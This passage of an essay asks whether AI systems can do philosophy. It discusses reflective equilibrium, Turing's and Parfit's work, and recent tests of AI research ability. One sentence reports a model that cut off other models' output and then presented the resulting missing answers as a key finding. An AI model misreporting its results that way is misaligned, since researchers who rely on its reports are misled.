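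The essay gives no error rate, so readers can't easily tell how often GPT-4o misread an author. A more basic limitation is that the map shows which positions philosophers tend to hold together, not which ones follow from each other. Most people who reject the Chinese room argument may think that the mind is a computer, but someone could consistently reject both the argument and that view. A map of what follows from what would look more like a dialectical structure, and somebody would have to check every argument in it. A reader would need to explore even a perfect map before knowing their way around in Sellars's sense. He compared that to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which is different from knowing facts about bicycles.

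### Coherent mistakes

A system of beliefs can be coherent and wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that some gamblers think a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads, and would also accept a general principle to that effect. Their principle and their judgements agree, so if agreement were enough to justify a belief, the gamblers' belief would be justified.

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that wide equilibrium gives the gamblers a reason to revise their principle, because it also has to fit the theory of probability. They accept that coherence can't create credibility out of nothing, so at least some beliefs must have some credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. But they leave the question of which beliefs these are to theories of perception, memory or intuition.

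A false system is also hard to keep coherent. *Understanding* (2026) discusses Catherine Elgin's point that people who manage it have to ignore a great deal. Someone who believes that the earth is flat, for example, has to explain time zones, lunar eclipses and flights over the Pacific. Any new fact could contradict the system, which is why Elgin wants accounts to be tied to evidence as well as coherent.

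That helps most with beliefs about the world. In ethics, it is much less clear what would force someone to give up a coherent but terrible view. A person who sincerely thinks that killing at random is required, and who revises every other moral belief to fit, needn't be wrong about eclipses or anything else we could check. This problem matters more to people who want true answers from philosophy than to those who want it to map the options. A machine that is very good at systematising could find more hidden contradictions than people do, but it could also find a way to save a bad starting point that a person would have given up as hopeless.

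### Whether ethics should be a system

Bernard Williams doubted that people should try to systematise ethics at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions his objection that Rawls's method didn't produce principles acceptable to everyone, and a reply that the objection confuses reflective equilibrium with Rawls's separate idea of a fair agreement between citizens. The reply seems right, but Williams had a broader worry. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he complained that moral theorists try to reduce our ethical ideas to a few very general ones, as if we had too many, when he thought we had too few. We say much more about an act when we call it treacherous or cruel than when we call it wrong, and a theory that keeps only "wrong" loses this information.

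Williams also thought that principles can get in the way. If a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one is his wife, he shouldn't need to consult a principle that permits husbands to favour their wives. Williams said that consulting it would be "one thought too many". A defender of principles can reply that the principle explains why the rescue was right even if the man didn't think of it when he jumped in. That answers the example fairly well, but not the complaint about losing information.

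Even consistency may work differently in ethics. Suppose you promised to meet a friend but drove an injured child to hospital instead. You did the right thing, but the promise still matters, and you owe your friend an explanation. When two factual beliefs conflict, you drop one entirely. Williams argued on similar grounds that moral conflicts are not always like contradictions between beliefs.

The best argument for systematising is that isolated moral judgements are often prejudices. Many people once felt sure that marriage between people of different races was wrong. A good way to show that they had no reason was to ask which principle explained their judgement and whether they accepted that principle in other cases. Williams could agree that we should ask for reasons and still deny that all good reasons must come from a few principles. The encyclopedia discusses a version of reflective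 equilibrium that fits this view, in which people make their judgements consistent with each other without needing any principles.

In the formal model, Williams would set the weight on systematicity to zero. The procedure would still remove the contradiction between the four claims about free will, as long as account had more weight than faithfulness, so it is possible to give up unity and keep consistency. For a machine that builds moral theories, the choice of that weight would matter a great deal. Moral theories, like theories about holes, make no predictions that could help anyone choose it.

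## Opening up an unexplored area

Philosophers who analyse knowledge start from a word that people already use, and those who look for a reflective equilibrium start from judgements they already hold. They have much less to start from in an unexplored area, where people haven't yet agreed on the questions, the central concepts or the standards of a good answer.

In an unexplored area, researchers don't yet agree on what the problem is, whereas even a very hard problem can be well defined. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody proved it until the 1990s, but mathematicians knew throughout what the question was, what its terms meant and what would settle it. *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning competition essay by Ruthenis, gives agent foundations as an example of an unexplored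 area. This field tries to say exactly what an agent is. Its researchers disagree about whether to begin with an ideal being that maximises something or with the structure of real agents, and about what it means for a real agent to have values. Anyone who claimed to have solved the problem of agency would first have to persuade the others that they had solved the right problem.

### Why solved questions leave philosophy

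Russell remarked in 1912 that people stop calling a subject philosophy as soon as they can get definite knowledge about it. The study of the heavens had become astronomy, and the study of the mind was turning into psychology. Newton still called his book on motion and gravity the mathematical principles of natural philosophy. In a 1956 lecture, J. L. Austin compared philosophy to a sun that now and then throws off a planet, which cools down and becomes a science. He hoped that a science of language would be next, and he thought that turning a part of philosophy into a science, or "kicking it upstairs", was the only way to get rid of it.

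This gives optimists a reply to Kaufman, who thinks that thousands of years of disagreement show that philosophers will never accumulate truths. David Wallace answered that the list of unresolved disputes results from a selection effect. Philosophers used to argue about whether matter consists of atoms, what motion is, whether the complexity of living things requires a designer, and whether the universe had a beginning. People have made enormous progress on all four, which is why few would now list them as philosophical problems. Kaufman's argument is like judging a hospital only by the patients still on its wards, who are ill however many others the doctors have cured.

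Wallace is right that the list can't show that philosophy fails, but his reply doesn't show that the remaining questions will be answered. The questions answered first were probably the easiest, and some of the others may never be answered. Russell thought that the birth of new sciences explained only part of philosophy's poor record. Some questions, such as whether good and evil matter to the universe or only to people, seemed to him unanswerable unless the human intellect became far more powerful.

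McGinn, in *Philosophical Philosophy*, holds that philosophy consists of timeless problems, different in kind from ordinary scientific ones, and will probably never end. On this view, questions about atoms and motion were never truly philosophical, even when philosophers worked on them. But nobody knows how to tell in advance which questions will turn out to be scientific. When Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* appeared in 1779, the question of how living things came to be so intricately organised looked as philosophical as any, yet Darwin answered it eighty years later.

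It is also debatable how much credit philosophers deserve for the questions that left philosophy. A physicist, Jean Perrin, convinced most of the remaining doubters that atoms exist, through his experiments on particles jostling in water. In the discussion below *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai 2019), an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, one commenter argued that philosophers are terrible at finding answers but very good at asking questions and cutting off a piece small enough for another science to work on. Another replied that physics is largely the philosophy of matter, so philosophy does provide answers. Whether to call physics philosophy is a matter of taste. But if philosophers' real talent is for finding questions and dividing them up, a machine that only answers questions is not doing what philosophers do best.

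### The case of ethics

Ethics is the hardest test for Wallace's reply, because so little of it has split off into separate fields. The best candidate is economics. Adam Smith was a professor of moral philosophy, and his successors study how markets behave without asking what a just price would be. But economists took over only the descriptive questions, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment. Whether a minimum wage is fair is still a question for ethics.

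Wallace's example was slavery. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and a philosopher who defended that today would find few allies. Someone replied to Wallace that philosophers shouldn't get the credit, which seems reasonable, given how much of the work abolitionists and enslaved people did. But even if philosophers deserved all the credit, slavery didn't leave philosophy the way atoms did. People stopped disagreeing about it without anyone founding a science whose methods a newcomer could learn and apply to the next moral question.

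Derek Parfit suggested another explanation at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that ethics without religion was very young, because many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, and that it was too early to predict whether moral philosophers would come to agree as mathematicians do. This was a fair point in 1984, but it gets weaker every decade. The area that Parfit opened up shows how far such work can get in forty years, and it can usefully be compared with an area that left philosophy almost completely.

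### Turing and the clerk

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given statement in a basic logical language is a logical truth. A clerk with no insight had to be able to follow it with pencil and paper. Nobody had defined "procedure", and until then nobody had needed to. When someone invents long division, everyone can see that it is a procedure. A definition becomes necessary only when someone suspects that *no* procedure will do the job, because they then have to say something about every possible procedure, including ones nobody has thought of.

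Alan Turing gave a definition in 1936 by considering what a clerk does while calculating. The clerk writes symbols in squares on paper. There can be only finitely many kinds of symbol, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a few symbols at a glance, which is why it's hard to compare two long rows of 9s without counting. Turing argued that the number of relevant states of mind is also finite. What the clerk does next depends only on the current state of mind and the symbols in view. Any complicated step breaks down into simple ones, in which the clerk changes a symbol, looks at a nearby square or enters a new state of mind.

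A machine can do all of this with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. These two rules, for example, add 1 to a number in binary, starting from its right-hand digit:

- If the square contains 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square contains 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

Starting with 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

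Turing could now prove that some tasks are beyond every machine of this kind. A later version of his proof is easier to follow. Suppose a machine H could determine, for any machine and any input, whether that machine eventually stops. We could then use H to build another machine, D, which receives the description of a machine and uses H to find out whether that machine would stop if given its own description. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D receives its own description, it therefore does the opposite of what H determined, so H is wrong and can't exist. Turing showed how to translate questions of this sort into logical statements, so a machine that could do what Hilbert and Ackermann wanted could also answer these questions, which is impossible.

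Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve Hilbert and Ackermann's problem, but their question was whether a clerk could solve it by following a procedure. To answer that, we also need the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a clerk could follow. No ordinary proof can establish this claim, because "a procedure a clerk could follow" is an informal idea. Logicians have since derived the claim from axioms about what clerks can do, but someone still has to argue for the axioms. The support for the claim comes from the philosophical part of Turing's paper, where he discusses symbols, glances and states of mind.

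A few months before Turing, Alonzo Church had published the same negative answer, using another definition of what people can calculate. The two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions, yet Kurt Gödel had told Church that his proposal was thoroughly unsatisfactory, and he accepted Turing's. The difference was that Church had a definition that fitted all the known examples, while Turing could explain why no example would ever fail to fit. Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing as it works, so it might pass through an unlimited number of states. It is hard to see how a clerk following fixed instructions could make use of this, but no theorem rules it out.

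Turing's definition is an unusually successful explication in Carnap's sense. Within thirty years, universities had departments for studying what machines can compute, and the people in them rarely had to think about the human clerks whose calculations Turing had analyzed.

### Parfit and the size of populations

Long before Parfit, people had asked how large a population the earth could feed. In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick noticed that the greatest total happiness might require a larger population with lower average happiness. In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit developed the more general question of what makes one population better than another when they differ in both who exists and how many people there are.

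Imagine three populations, with a number for how well each person's life goes. Anything above zero is a life worth living.

| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 at 10, and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

A+ is A with 100 extra people, whose lives are worth living and who take nothing from the first hundred. We can suppose that neither group knows the other exists. It is hard to believe that adding them makes things worse. B is better than A+ in total, on average and in equality, since the better-off half loses 2 each and the worse-off half gains 4 each. So if A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A.

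We can repeat both steps. We add 200 people at 3.2 to B, then bring everybody to 6.4. Each round doubles the population and lowers the shared level of welfare by a fifth, so after n rounds there are 100 × 2ⁿ people at 10 × 0.8ⁿ. After twenty rounds there are about 105 million people at 0.12, whose lives are barely worth living. Total welfare has risen from 1,000 to about 12 million. If every round is an improvement, this enormous population is better than A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

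We could avoid it by judging populations by their average welfare, so that A+ is worse than A. But suppose that 100 people live in torment at −10. Adding another 100 in torment at −9 would raise the average to −9.5, which would count as an improvement. Another idea is that an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 5. On this view, adding 100 people at 4 makes things worse by 100, whereas adding six people in torment at −10 makes things worse by only 90. So if we had to choose, we should add the tormented people.

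Parfit put the first step more cautiously than I-for-one arithmetic suggests: he claimed only that A+ is *not worse* than A.

This is weaker than "at least as good", because two populations may not be equally good even though neither is better. It still implies that B isn't worse than A. But even if C is no worse than B, and B is no worse than A, C could still be worse than A. In his last years Parfit tried to use this possibility to avoid the conclusion.

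Derek Parfit never found a theory of population ethics he could fully accept. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved that no theory can satisfy every condition on a short list, though each condition is hard to deny. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists published a joint statement saying that a theory shouldn't be rejected just because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Researchers in the field now share questions and concepts and can check each other's proofs, but they have no shared standard for choosing which condition to give up, so the subject has stayed in philosophy. An equilibrist could call this a success, since there is now an unusually good account of the possible positions and the drawbacks of each. But the work hasn't settled how many people there should be. It has mainly shown that every known answer has unpleasant implications.

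### What nobody had asked

Turing and Parfit each began with an idea that everyone thought they understood. The loose idea had worked because its possible precise definitions agree in ordinary cases. Long division counts as a procedure on any sensible definition, and total and average welfare rise and fall together as long as the number of people stays the same. Turing and Parfit looked for cases where the definitions disagree, though nobody had asked them to. Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a procedure, not a study of what clerks can do, and nobody had asked moral philosophers to compare Parfit's populations A and A+.

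Turing and Parfit weren't quite alone, though. Emil Post described a machine very like Turing's in 1936 without knowing of Turing's work. Parfit also wrote about a girl of 14 who decides to have a child now. The child will have a bad start in life, but if she waited she would have a different child, so it is hard to say whom her decision harms. Thomas Schwartz and Robert Adams also noticed this puzzle in the 1970s. Ruthenis thinks that new concepts usually depend on very few people, with Claude Shannon's theory of information as a plausible example, while several people often make more routine discoveries at about the same time. Turing and Parfit don't fit that claim well. If several people can reach such questions at about the same time, a capable machine may be able to reach them too.

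### Reasoning without a method

Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. It begins when they notice that they are confused. For example, someone with firm views about how to treat people may find that these views don't tell them how to treat insects, and can stop to think instead of applying the old rules anyway. Dai suggests that this kind of thinking may work on any problem but is painfully slow, so people do best to use it to invent faster methods, as they did with science and logic. This would explain why subjects leave philosophy once they have a method.

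One commenter thought probability could explain confusion more simply. If a coin has landed heads 1,000 times and then lands tails, you become less sure how it behaves and more inclined to experiment. This describes coins well because you know the possibilities in advance, but it fits logicians in 1930 less well. They had no definitions of a procedure to choose from, so they couldn't become less sure which one was right.

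Dai also compares philosophy to a variant of Turing's machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary machine solves a problem by stopping with the right answer. Schmidhuber's can keep revising its answer, and it solves the problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right. Such a machine can do what H couldn't. To find out whether a program ever stops, it writes "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. It always ends up with the right answer after at most one revision. But someone who sees "no" on the tape may never be able to tell whether that answer is final.

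Philosophers might be in the same position, getting closer to the truth without ever knowing that they have reached it. This hope is coherent, but the comparison gives no reason to think that philosophers' revisions eventually end.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they learn changes how they do both. Imitating the evaluation might not be too difficult for a machine. Dai expected the other two to be much harder, because there are few examples of new ideas to learn from, and nobody can observe how a thinker changes. We have Turing's paper, for instance, but no record of most of the thinking that led to it. Machine-learning systems have become much better at handling unfamiliar inputs since Dai wrote this in 2019, but we still don't have such records.

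### Ruthenis's definition

Ruthenis defines philosophical reasoning as the search for a new *ontology*, a small set of concepts that gives accurate predictions across a whole subject. Ruthenis wants this definition to be exact enough to show whether a piece of philosophy has succeeded. The theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, failed because it didn't work across the whole subject. Some materials get lighter when they burn and metals get heavier, so its defenders had to give phlogiston positive weight in the first case and negative weight in the second.

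Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the detailed facts about a subject, and H the proposed concepts. H is a good choice if, for every i,

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L's) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

In other words, once you know H, learning some of the details gives you almost no further information about the rest. Suppose three thermometers hang in the same room. Their readings rise and fall together, so each is evidence about the other two. But if you already know the room's temperature, each reading adds only that thermometer's own small error, and the errors are unrelated. Temperature is therefore a good H. Ruthenis counts finding H as philosophical reasoning, whether a philosopher or a physicist does it, but not using an H that somebody has already found, however difficult the work.

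This fits Turing fairly well. Once we describe a calculation by its table of rules, it makes no difference whether a clerk or a set of cogs carries it out, so people can study computation without studying either. But Turing found his concept by reasoning about what clerks could possibly do, not by looking for patterns in data about them.

The definition fits Parfit's work badly. Ruthenis thinks that people do moral philosophy by working out what lies behind their feelings. For example, imagining a theft that nobody could discover can help you find out whether stealing seems wrong to you or merely risky. You might then find that you dislike stealing, killing and making people cry because you don't want to hurt anyone. Ruthenis accepts that feelings can conflict, and that deciding which ones to leave out involves an "ought". In population ethics, that decision is most of the problem. Arrhenius's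 proof shows that we have to give up at least one strong conviction, and the definition can't help us choose which, because it assumes we have already chosen. Ruthenis also treats lasting disagreement as a sign that nobody has found the right concepts, which assumes that there are right ones to find.

### Answers to questions that people had already asked

Before the mathematical results of 2026, Ruthenis concluded that language models can't do this kind of reasoning because they have only learned concepts that people worked out for them. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with 337 results on open problems, which took an average of about three hours of computing each.

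As with Fermat's problem, mathematicians had already stated these problems and knew what would count as a solution. The solutions could still be original, since an old problem sometimes requires a new concept. Évariste Galois, for example, introduced groups around 1830 to work out which equations a certain kind of formula can solve. It isn't clear how often the AI proofs contain new concepts. In the discussion of Kaufman's essay, which began before the October release, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero described AI's proofs as largely the result of trying standard techniques until one works, though he called this an oversimplification. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Weinberg quotes, found the October results horribly written but thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". If what we can learn includes new concepts, Ruthenis was wrong, at least about mathematics.

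Weinberg thinks some philosophical problems can be treated the same way, such as whether a principle is compatible with a judgement, or which theory of one thing fits best with a given theory of another. Much of population ethics now consists of problems like these. A machine that was given the populations A, A+ and B could work out what each theory implies about them, but nobody could have given it those populations before Parfit came up with them.

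The models have done worse in tests of less tidy work. The research group Epoch AI tried six of them on tasks its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

Epoch's other tests suggest that a lack of imagination is only part of the models' problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) found that models could produce promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a careless mistake. It set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

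*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of originality. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, the better model achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. But newer models that had probably learned the paper's contents during training didn't match its improvement either, so knowing the idea wasn't enough to match the result. The test also had only one target paper, and Epoch chose the goal.

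### Choosing the question

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, and scores study design and choice of question separately. Yang (2026) gives some of the figures in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The test rated GPT-4's study designs better than Snyder's only 9% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 93% of the time. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder at choosing questions. No OpenAI model scored above 50% on that measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some of the less advanced models.

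OpenAI's models did not improve at both tasks together, which is evidence that the ability to choose questions is at least partly separate from general ability. But Fable 5.1's result shows that a language model can learn to choose questions well. Hall and Myers also mention other analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. All of this concerns established fields, where researchers can learn from earlier work what a good question looks like, while Turing and Parfit had much less earlier work to learn from.

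The main reason to expect slow progress is that training works best when a program can score the result, and it can take decades to find out whether a question was good. Developers could try giving a model only texts written before some date and rewarding it for asking questions that later proved fruitful. They would have plenty of examples from ordinary research but very few questions like Turing's. The model might also learn to predict which topics become fashionable rather than which are worth studying.

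However, according to Yang, models were also poor at designing studies for nearly two years before they improved sharply in early 2026. In a 2026 interview, the research organisation Forethought discussed with Dai whether AI's skill at philosophy must lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. A lag is probably not inevitable, but it seems likely for as long as developers rely mainly on results that a program can check.

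It would be interesting to train a model only on texts from before 1936 and give it Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. It might arrive at the question of what a clerk can do by following rules. But it might also propose some other question that nobody has ever asked, and then somebody would have to decide whether that question was any good. Such judgments can be hard even for experts. Gödel rejected Church's definition, though he was as well qualified as anyone to judge it.

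## Whether the work reduces to generating arguments

Few philosophers will ever ask a question like Turing's. Most take a problem that others have already stated and look for an objection nobody has raised, or a distinction that gets round one. If clarifying concepts and putting beliefs in order involve nothing else, there is a simple argument that machines will end up doing both better than people:

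1. Clarifying and systematising consist of producing and assessing arguments, distinctions and counterexamples.
2. A search can find these.
3. Machines can search far more than people can.
4. Someone or something can pick out the good results.
5. So machines will do the work better than people.

The first two premises have able defenders but are more doubtful than the third, which is hard to deny if it is only about quantity. The fourth depends on whether anyone can recognise good philosophy without an answer key.

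### The case for searching

In the comments on Kaufman's essay, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero comes close to endorsing the whole argument. Jimenez-Cordero thinks that even if philosophers never agree on the truth, they accumulate results about which positions face which problems. Behaviourists, for example, held that being in pain is just being disposed to wince, groan and so on. Hilary Putnam replied by imagining "super-Spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. You can see that this is a problem for behaviourism without knowing what pain is.

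Jimenez-Cordero calls much of this work "combinatorial mapping". A philosopher tries one type of objection after another against a view until one works, or invents a variant of the view and checks which of the old objections it avoids. On this account, the process is largely mechanical, and the main difficulty is the number of combinations. Computers are good at working through large numbers of combinations.

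In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* (2023), Clay and Ontiveros argue for the weaker claim that philosophers will do better with AI tools than without them. The tools would help philosophers find plausible alternatives to their own views, find relevant literature, detect mistakes, have new thoughts, ask worthwhile questions and justify claims. Philosophers who do these things better are more likely to reach true beliefs, or at least get closer to them, which Clay and Ontiveros count as progress.

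For example, AI tools could help philosophers find alternatives to their views. Suppose a philosopher judges populations by their average welfare. A tool that recorded how philosophical claims are related could show that this view sometimes favours adding people in torment. It could then list similar views without that consequence, and another tool could simulate a defender of one of them. The philosopher might have thought of these views without help, but could easily have missed one from a field they never read.

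The weak step in Clay and Ontiveros's argument is their claim that getting better at these tasks "could not fail" to make true beliefs more likely. Someone with a false view can use the same tools to find the version of it that is hardest to refute. Philosophers have done this without such tools for centuries, and Chalmers thinks the main result is sophisticated disagreement. The tools will make true beliefs more likely only if true views are easier to defend than false ones when both sides have equally good help, which may be so but needs an argument.

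Strohmaier's more specific reason for thinking that scale matters in philosophy is that its areas depend on each other. To answer a question in metaphysics, a philosopher may first have to settle something about language, knowledge or physics. In the four claims about free will, for example, whether determinism is true is partly a matter for physics, what "able" means is partly a matter of language, and whether anyone deserves blame is a matter for ethics. If a question depends on five others and each of those has four serious answers, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Hardly anyone knows the literature on all five. An AI system could read all of it, translate the theories into formal language and use other programs to look for counterexamples.

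Strohmaier expects this to work best in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of evidence and belief, where programs can check many of the results. He thinks it requires only modest originality, of the kind AI systems have already shown in disproving a conjecture in geometry and finding a new way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices. Both results are mathematical, though, and in October 2026 Strohmaier accepted that there was still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. The dependence he describes also has a drawback, because anyone who rejects a disputed claim about language or knowledge can reject an answer in metaphysics that relies on it.

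Bentham's Bulldog expects that once there are enormous numbers of very capable AIs, the physical world will limit the speed of research, since no amount of thinking makes a drug trial finish sooner. Philosophy is mostly a priori, so it could move faster. This seems right for Newcomb's problem but is less convincing for free will, because one of the four claims is about physics. More importantly, a subject that needs no experiments lacks what most often forces scientists to give up a theory. People argued about atoms for over two thousand years before experiments settled the matter, and a thousand times as many arguments probably would not have settled it sooner.

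### How Pensatura stores an argument

Pensatura, a system that Clay and Ontiveros presented in November 2026, is an attempt to build up philosophical arguments on a large scale. Its basic unit is an argument record, which contains the premises, the conclusion, and a *support claim* about how the premises support the conclusion. The support claim can have its own grounds and objections.

It helps to keep this claim separate because some objections refute neither the premise nor the conclusion. Suppose the premise is that the pavement is wet, the conclusion is that it has rained, and the support claim is that wet pavements are usually the result of rain. Showing that the pavement is dry would refute the premise. Someone might instead point out that a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past. The pavement is still wet, and it may have rained, but the wet pavement is no longer much of a reason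 to think so. If the record contained only premises and conclusions, it would be unclear where to put this objection.

Adding the support claim to the premises leads to a regress, as Lewis Carroll showed in a dialogue of 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises but asks Achilles why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too, but asks why he must accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles adds a fourth premise, and they never finish. Keeping the support claim separate from the premises avoids this regress, but the grounds for that claim form another argument, with its own support claim. The record has to stop at a step that someone or something accepts without further argument. For the arguments Pensatura can formalise, the proof checker Lean can do this by comparing each step with fixed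 rules. Most philosophical arguments are more like the one about the pavement, and for those a person or a model has to judge whether the premises support the conclusion.

Pensatura also keeps rival readings of a text with their sources, and separates improvements to an argument from what its author argued. It would record Dana Scott's repair of Gödel's proof as an improvement, so that nobody mistook it for Gödel's own version. Because the system keeps its results, if someone refutes a premise, it should be possible to find every conclusion that relied on it.

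Pensatura also has what its builders call "machinery for probabilistic assessment", which could be useful even for valid arguments. Suppose a valid argument has five premises, each 90% probable. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how they are related. So even if each premise looks fairly safe, the argument may show only that its conclusion is at least as likely as not.

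Clay and Ontiveros report that they have a working prototype with these features, which so far deals with philosophical questions about AI research. Clay calls it more impressive than anything they imagined in 2019. But Clay helped build it, and a description of how the system stores arguments can't show how good the arguments are. Clay also wants it to cover questions well beyond AI and eventually to help with decisions in medicine and policymaking, but it does neither yet. Clay asks philosophers to help work out what would make such a system a success, so that standard isn't settled.

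In 2023, Clay and Ontiveros thought people would have to check what such tools produced. If a tool recorded that one claim supports another, a philosopher would need to judge whether it does. They imagined something like a journal, to which philosophers would submit sets of claims and rules of inference, and whose reviewers would reject any that were too far from sound. Machines do more of this work in Pensatura, which uses AI tasks to examine the objections as well as to develop the arguments.

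### What a search can find

To search for something, you need a set of possibilities and a way of getting through it. A chess program gets its possibilities from the rules of the game. For philosophy, the simplest set contains every possible string of words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they include every twenty-word objection anyone will ever make using that vocabulary. In this sense the second premise is true but useless. A useful search needs something to guide it towards the good objections, and language models are promising because they can at least skip the gibberish.

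Combinations of existing ideas form a more manageable set. Clay and Ontiveros think many new thoughts come from relating two old concepts. Their example is "effective justice", which combines justice with effective altruism, the project of doing as much good as possible with one's resources. A machine could go through every pair of concepts in an encyclopedia of philosophy.

Gettier's counterexample shows why combining known ingredients isn't always enough. Each of the three conditions in the definition of knowledge he attacked (belief, truth and justification) can hold or fail, so there are eight combinations, and none of them looks like a counterexample. Smith, with the ten coins in his pocket, meets all three conditions, but his case has a fourth feature: his reason for the belief has nothing to do with what makes it true. Once someone adds this feature to the list, the problem case is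 easy to find. Whenever a set of conditions seems sufficient but isn't, the counterexample has to differ from ordinary cases in some respect that the definition leaves out, and the hard part is thinking of that respect.

Language models can often find counterexamples to a definition. For the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, which doesn't mention work, the model that Drucker and Mahowald tested came up with a stressed professional poker player. A fairly short list of features, such as luck, deception, coercion and ignorance, would cover a large share of famous thought experiments, so a well-guided search could probably find many ordinary counterexamples. New concepts are harder to find. Turing's machine looks like a combination of a clerk and a typewriter only to people who already know which of the clerk's features to keep.

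The first premise covers only arguments, distinctions and counterexamples, but Clay and Ontiveros's own list of tasks also includes asking worthwhile questions. A defender of the premise could add questions to it, along with concepts and the purposes they serve. That would make the first premise more plausible but the fourth less plausible, because a good question is harder to recognise than a valid argument.

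Whether the first premise is true also depends on what philosophy is for. People who want true answers, or a map of the possible positions, can accept something like it. For Wittgenstein, the work isn't finished until the confused person stops being confused, and for Hadot it isn't finished until someone lives differently. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes Seth Lazar, the executive editor of a new annual series on the philosophy of AI, who says that AI systems can now write a superficially plausible philosophy paper in a single attempt. The series is based on the view that philosophical progress is more than accumulating true claims, and its annual conference is a large part of the plan. That makes sense if discussion is part of the work, since producing a paper in a minute doesn't shorten the time needed to discuss it.

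### More than anyone can read

Imagine, purely as an illustration, that a machine has a list of 1,000 philosophical claims and looks for interesting conflicts among them, three claims at a time. The number of sets of three is

(1,000 × 999 × 998) / 6 = 166,167,000.

Dividing by 6 corrects for counting the same three claims in six different orders. If only one set in 10,000 is worth a person's attention, about 16,600 sets remain. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A search of sets of three would also miss the conflict about free will, because any three of those four claims are consistent. There are about 41 billion sets of four, and if one in 10,000 of those is worth reading, they would take more than a million hours at the same pace.

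The one in 10,000 is invented, but some fields already produce more than people can read. Dana Moshkovitz, whom Weinberg quotes, found OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 "impossible to read" without the help of AI. Pensatura uses about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is perhaps 1.5 billion words, which would take 12,500 people eight hours to read. Much of it will be sources and drafts that nobody needs to read, but Clay expects usage to rise to hundreds of billions of tokens a day by the end of March 2027.

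Machines could do much of the reading too. Many of the 16,600 conflicts might be versions of the same one, as thousands of possible Gettier cases all illustrate a single point, and a program could group them. Sometimes one result makes a long list unnecessary. Arrhenius's proof covers all theories of population ethics, including those nobody has thought of, so he didn't have to examine them one at a time. If a search ended in a theorem like that, a person could read it in an afternoon. A laboratory that just wants a reliable answer might not mind if nobody ever read most of the arguments behind it. An equilibrist would mind more, since somebody has to understand the map.

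It is also unclear how much a longer search helps. Strohmaier argues that spending more on computing will bring better results, because there is always another counterexample to consider. In Drucker and Mahowald's fifty-round experiment, new counterexamples kept appearing long after they had stopped improving the definitions, and some concepts never reached a stable definition. That was a single experiment with a simple set-up, so a better search might keep improving the definitions for longer.

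### Arguments don't choose their premises

Clay and Ontiveros illustrate machine reasoning with a small program that contains two claims: there could be a physical duplicate of you that isn't conscious, and if there could be, eliminative materialism is false. Eliminative materialism is the view that some familiar mental states, in this case consciousness, don't exist. The program derives from the two claims that this view is false.

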